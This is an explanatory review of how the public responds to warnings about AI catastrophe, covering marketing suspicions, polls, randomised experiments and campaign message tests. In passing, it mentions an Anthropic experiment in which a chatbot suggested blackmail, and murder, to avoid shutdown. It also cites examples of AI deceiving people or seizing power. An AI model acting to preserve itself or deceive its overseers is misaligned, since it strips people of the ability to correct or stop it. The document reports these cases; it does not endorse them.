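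The suspicion is several years old. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so to people who remember the episode, he was giving such warnings before Anthropic existed. But in 2019 OpenAI was worried about how people might use the program, not about extinction.

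The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts about its technology at face value and presents them as dangers. He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, who gain attention and funding if the technology seems important. Applied to AI, his argument would cover independent campaigners as well as company heads.

By 2023 the complaint was appearing in coverage of Altman's testimony to the US Senate. Fortune (2023) described a worry that fear of AI supported the industry's claim that its products are "oh so powerful and therefore valuable". It also warned that public alarm could produce bad laws. Altman openly acknowledged the danger that new rules might favour big companies such as his own.

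In April 2026 Altman accused a competitor, Anthropic, of "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* also connects Altman's remark to a warning about unemployment that Amodei had repeated just after the announcement. Altman was not a neutral judge, since he sells a rival product. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI released its own security tool soon afterwards and restricted access to it too. Both companies may have seen a real danger, or OpenAI may have noticed how well the restriction worked as publicity.

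### Replies to the charge

One reply to the suspicion of marketing is that companies that wanted only to sell AI would not invite governments to control it. After the warnings of September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, planned a briefing for other senators. A ban would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI at least as much as their smaller competitors. Several company heads have told Axios privately that they fear a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election.

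This reply works against the idea that companies welcome any regulation their warnings bring, but it is weaker against the idea that they want moderate regulation and have misjudged how far politicians might go. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such rules could protect the public and also be easier for a large company to meet, so a listener can infer little from support for them about why a company head gave a warning.

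Warnings may also put customers off, which is another reason to doubt that they are good marketing. Fortune (2026) compares Amodei's constant talk of safety with the practice of airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word out of their advertising because it makes people think of crashes. An NBC News poll cited by Axios found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In some, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. If fear sold AI to ordinary people, one would expect at least some companies to use it in their commercials.

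Companies have more than one audience, however, and a warning could drive away some of Anthropic's household customers but still impress investors or a defence ministry. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said on a conference call quoted by Axios that the warnings were partly fundraising, partly a way for companies to justify their existence and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, who heads a consultancy for executives, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. These are informed guesses about motives, and neither man offers a way to test them.

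The strongest reply to the suspicion of marketing is that many of the people who warn have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies, and some employees have given up well-paid jobs, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech. The usual marketing charge does not explain why these people warn. Vinsel's version might, since campaigners also depend on donations and attention, but the sums are much smaller, and someone who wanted money or attention could choose an easier cause.

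Some campaigners are also less independent of the companies than they look. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too close to the companies to propose solutions that would badly hurt those businesses. If he is right, these ties weaken the movement's demands rather than lead it to invent a danger.

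### How much of the public suspects marketing

The best available measure of public suspicion that AI warnings are marketing is a Politico poll of more than 2,000 US adults in September 2026, since the many articles on the subject show what commentators think. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published on the technology site Futurism, reports that 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were warning about existential risks as a marketing stunt. About two thirds thought there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

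Landymore concludes that the sceptics are a loud minority and that most people are "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll supports the first claim well, but the second goes too far because the article does not report what the other 74% thought. They could include people who consider the warnings exaggerated but sincere, people who think company heads want to influence regulation, and people with no opinion. Belief in the danger is also weak evidence of trust in those who describe it, since respondents may have formed that belief in other ways, such as from films or their own experience of chatbots.

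A comparison with Quinnipiac's poll shows that, in the same month, nearly three times as many Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies (74%) as called their warnings a stunt (26%). The questions and samples differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Many people seem to distrust these leaders for other reasons, such as their wealth or their possible effect on jobs, without thinking the warnings are a sales technique.

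The Pew Research Center asked more broadly whether people exaggerate the importance of AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that 21% of US adults thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it is. Another 36% thought people were describing it about right, and 36% thought people were making too little of it. Yam had expected more people to be tired of the subject. The question covers everything about AI, including its benefits, so someone could answer "bigger deal" because they doubt that it will cure diseases.

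These surveys don't separate three judgements about a company head: whether he believes his own warning, whether it helps his company, and whether it is true. Someone who agreed with Serazio could answer yes to all three. A poll that offered only "sincere" and "marketing stunt" as answers would force that person to choose, and would hide the most careful form of the suspicion. Asking the three questions separately would also show how many people reject a warning because of who benefits from it, which is the early judgement one would expect the marketing charge to produce.

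### "Then why are you building it?"

Listeners often make a simpler objection, that company heads who believe AI might kill everyone should stop making it. Two listeners who make this objection would both tell a pollster that they do not trust the speaker, but they may draw opposite conclusions about the warning. One may infer that he does not believe it, and so give it no weight. The other may infer that he believes it and is reckless, which makes the danger seem greater because someone willing to take such a risk controls the technology.

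Amodei's answer, as Axios describes it, is that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. This argument assumes that others are likely to build such systems anyway, that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and that its participation does not speed up the race so much that the extra care is wasted. Lay listeners cannot check any of these assumptions. A company could also make the same argument whatever its motives, so hearing it gives listeners little reason to change their minds about Amodei.

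It is consistent for a company head to want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose its business, and the remaining companies might continue anyway. If they all slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. In September 2026, Amodei asked the leading US companies to cooperate on a slowdown, and Landymore reports that both Musk and Altman endorsed his appeal. But a company risks little by agreeing in public if it expects the agreement to fail. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. How the companies respond if governments offer them a workable agreement would be much better evidence of what they believe than their public support.

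Most of the public does not seem to accept that the AI race has to continue at its present speed. Ortutay and Sanders report an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These people largely agree with what Amodei says he wants, but they may still hold it against him that he has not done it.

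### Sponsored creators

Some campaign groups avoid the suspicion that company heads face by paying people whom audiences already know. ControlAI is a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one video ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and that an episode it sponsored of SciShow, the author Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

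Paying online creators to warn about AI fits how people learn about the subject better than it fits whom they say they trust. In Bryson Gillette's survey, social media was among the top sources of information about AI, along with traditional news and science communicators, but the most trusted sources of guidance were researchers and international bodies. A creator can reach people who would never read a university report, and may have earned their trust over years of videos on other subjects. Payment puts that trust at some risk, because viewers who learn that a campaign group paid for a warning have the same kind of reason to doubt it as they would if it came from a company head about to sell shares.

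Green's case shows how far a messenger's views can differ from a sponsor's. He told the Inquirer that he wanted to show viewers a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His audience might find a warning on his channel more credible because he is not a campaigner, but less credible if they knew that he doubts it himself. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives viewers some reason to think that the payment did not determine his interest in the subject.

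Other creators receive training instead of payment for a particular video. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supports experienced creators for eight weeks, and 60% of what they post in that time must concern AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She said they might not otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety. Hearing about catastrophe from someone they associate with advice about work could make the warning easier for them to accept, or lead them to understand it as a warning about employers.

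Opponents have used this spending to make their own accusation of marketing. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. The amounts the Inquirer reports are small compared with what AI companies raise, but his accusation could still persuade a listener who learns of the payments from him before the creator mentions them.

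Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate, even without a sponsor, because they depend on views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views, though a view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed the video.

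## Randomised experiments on warnings and arguments

A poll cannot separate the effect of a warning from everything else that shapes opinion, but experimenters can do so by choosing at random who reads the warning. Readers and non-readers will then be alike on average in their politics, distrust of institutions and experience of losing work to AI. If their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

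Random assignment does not make the participants typical of the public, and several research teams recruited theirs through the website Prolific. The teams also mostly recorded answers in the same session as the reading, so their results provide little evidence of how long a change of opinion lasts.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 to test the distraction hypothesis. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

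Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would not differ in tone or political slant.

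Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined several judgements, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of hypotheses, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

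| What participants rated | Study and scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
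| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people more willing to believe that AI could cause one, but the effect was small, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe also does not mean believing that it is likely to.

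Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The only decrease was in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought the impact of present harms would be smaller. One would most expect distraction to affect ratings of impact, because unemployment can look minor beside extinction. But the decrease was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The figures from Study 3 imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of the three ten-point ratings of present harms by more than about 0.2 points. In Study 2, half of the participants were British, and every participant rated only one statement about present harms instead of all of them. Either difference, or chance, might explain why the results differed.

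*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and concludes that the headlines about catastrophe clearly increased concern about present harms. Study 1 supports this, but in Study 3 the increases were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

The experiments also do not show whether present harms became less salient. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Because the comparison group read nothing, the experiments cannot separate the effect of reading about catastrophe from the effect of reading any bad news about AI.

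In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. In Study 3, however, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes but about equal in impact. One objection, raised in the LessWrong post, is that people can think an outcome less likely without being less concerned about it. The equal impact ratings are also odd, since the registered voters who compared 18 AI scenarios thought existential risks much more serious than the others. People who rate both biased decisions and human extinction as highly "significant" may have little room on a ten-point scale to show which they think is worse.

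### Whether warnings distract institutions

Many people who hold the distraction hypothesis worry more about governments and funders than about newspaper readers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument formally. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
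- technology executives dominate the public debate on policy while asking to regulate themselves
- companies steer discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrate their legislation on AI that does not exist yet

The argument is that these effects would draw attention away from the harm AI does today. All four could occur even if no ordinary reader became less worried about bias or jobs, so the Zurich experiments barely test this version of the hypothesis.

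The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that money and attention are finite, and that the Center for AI Safety conceded this in its statement by calling for the risk of extinction to be a "priority". He said that reducing bias or job losses costs companies a great deal, whereas they could respond to the risk of extinction with reports, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories. His argument assumes that governments would ask for nothing more demanding, which is less plausible when a warning comes with a demand to stop building superintelligence.

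Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that distraction might spread because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up concentrating on one subject. An experiment in which each person reads headlines alone would miss this. But the essay's main concern is that AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than from AI's present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that fear of extinction distracts people from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

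In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) applies the hypothesis to European law. He writes that a few years ago officials used "AI risks" to mean proven problems such as discrimination. Then, in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This order of events does not show that the warning caused the change, because she could have wanted a weaker law to help European companies compete, whatever she thought about extinction.

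People who warn of extinction gained influence in Brussels. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions the same speech and notes that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the Commission's code of practice for AI. But the distraction hypothesis also needs evidence that officials did less about present harms as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign in the United States that concern about extinction has drawn attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller models. Britain's example gives the claim more support. Three of the four discussions of risk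 at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with dangers related to extinction, and one with threats to democracy, fairness and human rights. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

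The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, took the distraction hypothesis seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Legislators who watch for this distraction are probably less likely to be distracted.

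In late 2023, an AI governance researcher collected figures on funding and public interest that suggest the same thing, though they cover only the months after extinction first became a major news story that spring. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also increased.

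The main exception was copyright. For each standard deviation rise in searches about existential risk, searches about copyright tended to be about 0.3 standard deviations lower than general interest in AI would predict, though they still grew strongly over the whole period. The researcher called this negative relationship weak evidence, because other events could have influenced both kinds of search and "copyright" covers much more than AI. Foundations can also take months to decide on grants, so the Ford money may reflect opinions formed before the warnings.

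Neither the researcher nor Swoboda's team was neutral. The researcher felt closer to the people who worry about extinction, and Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on the same figures, so their conclusion is only partly independent evidence. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had believed the distraction argument, has also abandoned it. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and said he had seen neither. He thought that since Biden's order, campaigners on present harms and on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

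Present harms might still have received even more attention without the warnings. The release of ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more prominent, which could have hidden some distraction from present harms. Reducing present harms and preventing extinction can also conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from a model's training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. A regulator with a small staff might therefore have to choose between the two aims. Researchers could test for distraction by briefing a random half of legislators' assistants on extinction and the rest on an unrelated subject, then comparing how much time each group later spent on bills about discrimination or employment.

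### Present harms first, then the warning

The Zurich experiments tested whether hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Dexsin's conjecture is about the reverse, that people who already think of AI as theft reject warnings they hear, so the experiments don't test it. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed this out and wanted to see research "going the other way around" before drawing a conclusion about both.

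Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about present harms and then rate the risk of catastrophe. Comparing those ratings with the ratings from a group that read nothing would show whether the headlines made catastrophe seem more or less likely. Their article shows the ratings in a graph but gives numerical estimates only for the effects of headlines about catastrophe. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the missing estimate.

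Even that estimate would test only part of the conjecture. The group that read about present harms never read a warning, so its ratings cannot show how credible participants would have found one. The headlines also did not create a grievance. Reading five news items about bias is very different from losing commissions as an illustrator. No published experiment appears to have tested the discrediting effect directly by reminding some people of copied art, bias or lost jobs before a catastrophic-risk warning and others afterwards.

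In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific for an experiment on AI's energy use. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity in a year as Ireland uses. A control group read neither. Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment, on their own life and work, and on humanity, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

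The text about electricity use lowered the average rating for the environment by 29 points. It also lowered the rating for humanity by 10.5 points, although it mentioned no other danger from AI. The affect heuristic predicts that one complaint will affect wider judgements in this way. But the text opened with the challenge of climate change, so people might also have reasoned that a technology that worsens climate change is bad for humanity. The text about energy savings raised the rating for the environment by 21 points and hardly changed the rating for humanity.

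Participants also seemed to treat very different kinds of AI as one thing. Those who had read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on a similar scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group the technologies under the broad label "AI". If so, a grievance about image generators could affect what people think of a future superintelligence, even though the two have little in common. Participants' ratings of what AI will do to humanity moved in a direction that fits the supporting effect better than the discrediting one. This is only a hint, because a person can expect AI to be bad for humanity without expecting it to kill anyone, and because participants had no company head or campaigner to distrust.

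Some people in politics may already be reacting in the way Dexsin described. The LessWrong post says that arguments over AI ethics have made "safety" a hated word in the US administration and among many in Congress. Its author finds these officials willing to discuss extinction once somebody explains it, but says that the word makes it hard to get them to listen. If so, they are judging the warning early because they associate it with present harms. However, the author doesn't say how many such conversations took place, and has an interest in blaming a rival group for the difficulty.

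### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger. Among both those who read about energy savings and those who read about electricity use, half learned that the information came from a scientist or a scientific study, and the rest that it came from a news article. The source made almost no difference. The text about electricity use lowered the rating for the environment by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. Of the many answers compared, only the preference for refrigerators with AI differed reliably between sources. With so many comparisons, one difference could easily arise by chance.

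This is weak evidence that the speaker matters little for catastrophic-risk warnings. Neither messenger had anything to gain, and the journalist was in effect relaying scientists' findings. The gap in readers' trust was much larger between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. The texts in the energy study also contained figures with a link to their source, so readers had less need to rely on the messenger, but nobody can link to a measurement of how likely superintelligence is to end humanity. A fairer test would attribute the same warning to the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned and a university researcher.

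### Arguments for the risk of extinction

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed full arguments to about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

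Ten of the texts were arguments from Grace and Young's (2024) *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals and become powerful enough to achieve them. The eleventh text was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as another argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

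In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If the arguments had no effect and people moved up or down at random, a gap this wide between increases and decreases would appear about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding participants who read about music. AI Impacts described its poll as "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error checking.

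In the first round, AI Impacts presented each argument with a short list of objections, such as the point that companies also pursue their own goals and have not destroyed humanity. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it still said that they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the objections in two later rounds, estimates rose overall. Something else might have changed between rounds, but random movement would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to seven.

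People who hear a warning in public usually hear objections too, so a small rise after an argument alone may overstate the argument's effect in a debate. A commenter on the report suggested following every objection with a reply, which might cancel the objection's effect or reverse the result again.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, and Rethink Priorities also got lower estimates when it offered verbal categories instead of percentages. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, and Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, thought these made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the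 same point twice, so a researcher who used only sliders could mistake imprecise answers for changes of opinion.

People found the control text more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from an irrelevant one. One would expect this result if people were not weighing reasons. But the text was relevant to some people, since music is one of the areas where people complain that AI copies artists and takes their work. A reader might have agreed that AI threatens something human without taking the text to be about extinction, which would be a case of reinterpretation. The ranking is unreliable because only about 45 people read each text.

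The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners rely on it heavily. A commenter suggested that the probability it quoted could explain this. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates beforehand averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many of those who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate. If this explanation is right, the warning backfired because participants found the experts credible.

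The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people using AI as a tool with catastrophic results or making changes too fast to manage. Arguments about a new kind of agent with its own goals raised them less. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI acting on its own.

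A longer text may not do much better. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes a test on readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, who probably knew much more about the subject than the public. After they read essays about AI risk, their self-rated concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Most finished the essays. Only about 10% were fairly sure who had written them, so the author's reputation is unlikely to explain much of the change.

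### Frightening articles and human-like language

An article that frightens readers can raise their estimate of a danger even when they find it less credible than a hopeful article. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

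The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. But it scored lower on message credibility than the hopeful article. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, although the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

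Ranking these articles by credibility would have given nearly the opposite order from ranking them by readers' belief in the danger. The dissertation attributes the rise in perceived risk mainly to fear. That claim is weaker than the comparison between articles, because readers were randomly assigned to articles but not to levels of fear. People who already thought AI dangerous may have been more easily frightened. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results, and the dissertation advises interpreting them with caution.

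Critics of AI warnings often object to their wording, because a sentence about what an AI "wants" or "thinks" may lead readers to imagine a mind. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who had passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts described the technology in human terms and half did not. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

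Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace workers, whether testing can make it safe, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the changes in their answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on every measure except how well AI could do a teacher's job, where it was inconclusive. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive.

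These texts were neutral explanations, so the result applies only partly to catastrophic-risk warnings. Replacing a few words in an article about chatbots barely changes its meaning. But when a warning says that an AI might deceive people to avoid being shut down, the deception and the motive are part of the claim, and removing them would change the warning. The study does suggest that a stray "thinks" or "decides" has little immediate effect on readers, though Hou and colleagues note that years of exposure to such language might have more.

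A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, including a prediction that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's impact on society (the data favoured a change over no change by about 147,000 to one) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37 to one). Their expectations about AI replacing workers stayed roughly the same, with the data favouring no change by about seven to one. The packet therefore did not make job losses seem less likely, although the questions did not measure how much people cared about them.

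The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the warning, was inconclusive. To avoid repetition, participants responded to different statements about control before and after reading, and everyone saw them in the same order. If the later statements were easier or harder to agree with, that could have hidden a real change or created a false one. The same weakness affects the result on safety testing. Hou and colleagues also tested only whether the Doomsday group's answers changed over time, and did not compare that change with the changes in the groups that read neutral texts. The finding that the Doomsday group's view of AI's impact on society worsened is more reliable, because it came from a single question about whether AI is good or bad for society.

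## Message tests by campaigners and pollsters

Campaigners look for the message most likely to make people act, such as by signing a petition or writing to their representatives. This is a different aim from making a warning believable, and a message can achieve one without the other. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations compared six themes for talking to Americans about AI, and existential risk came last.

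### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the three organisations, surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give most of them high marks, which makes the messages hard to rank. MaxDiff avoids this by making people choose between messages.

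Participants saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in total, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,540 times. If, to use invented numbers, participants picked one message as best 600 times and as worst 1,200 times, its score on a simple count would be (600 − 1,200) / 3,540, or about −0.17. Such scores can run from −1 to 1. Zero means that best and worst picks balance, both here and in the results that Trippenbach and colleagues report.

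Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so if some messages score above zero, others have to score below it. Respondents must make both picks even if any of the four messages would persuade them to sign a petition, or if none of them would. A low score therefore shows that the other messages did better, but not whether the message had any effect. In the invented example, the losing message was still picked as the best of four in 17% of its appearances, compared with 25% for an average message. If the same people kept picking it, a campaign that needed a few thousand committed volunteers might find them in that minority.

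### What came first and last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Participants more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

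These averages come from only three messages per theme, so one bad message can lower a theme's average a lot. In one of the mental health messages, a person said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average rose to about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than message style, but they list the small number of messages as a limitation.

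The result also applies more to extinction than to catastrophe in general. A warning that AI could help someone use weapons of mass destruction implies very large numbers of deaths, yet that theme scored higher than both inequality and mental health. It did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised its score.

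Participants did not say whether they believed any of the messages. The test aimed to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but sees no way to prevent it could reasonably pick the extinction message as the worst every time. The result is therefore compatible with the September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

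Surveys that let people judge each item separately can give a very different impression. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. About 70% of voters supported major fines or penalties for AI companies if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. A forced choice would have ranked one of these cases above the other. The answers show that people can take a present harm and a loss of control equally seriously, though they don't show which case would get people to act.

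### Saying and doing

People are also poor judges of what will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said that gentle, polite messages about climate change would motivate them. When the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones did better, as did messages about local floods and messages that told people what to do instead of asking. MaxDiff is more demanding than asking people what they like, but it still records people's predictions of their own behaviour.

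A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, the research organisation Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

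*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, proposed dividing participants between eight conditions and comparing their intentions and actions. If the trial followed that plan, one harm could do well without extinction doing badly, so extinction's last place is better evidence than the MaxDiff result. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that reading about it had a seventh of the effect of reading about the top-scoring harm. The LessWrong post also doesn't give separate petition figures for each harm.

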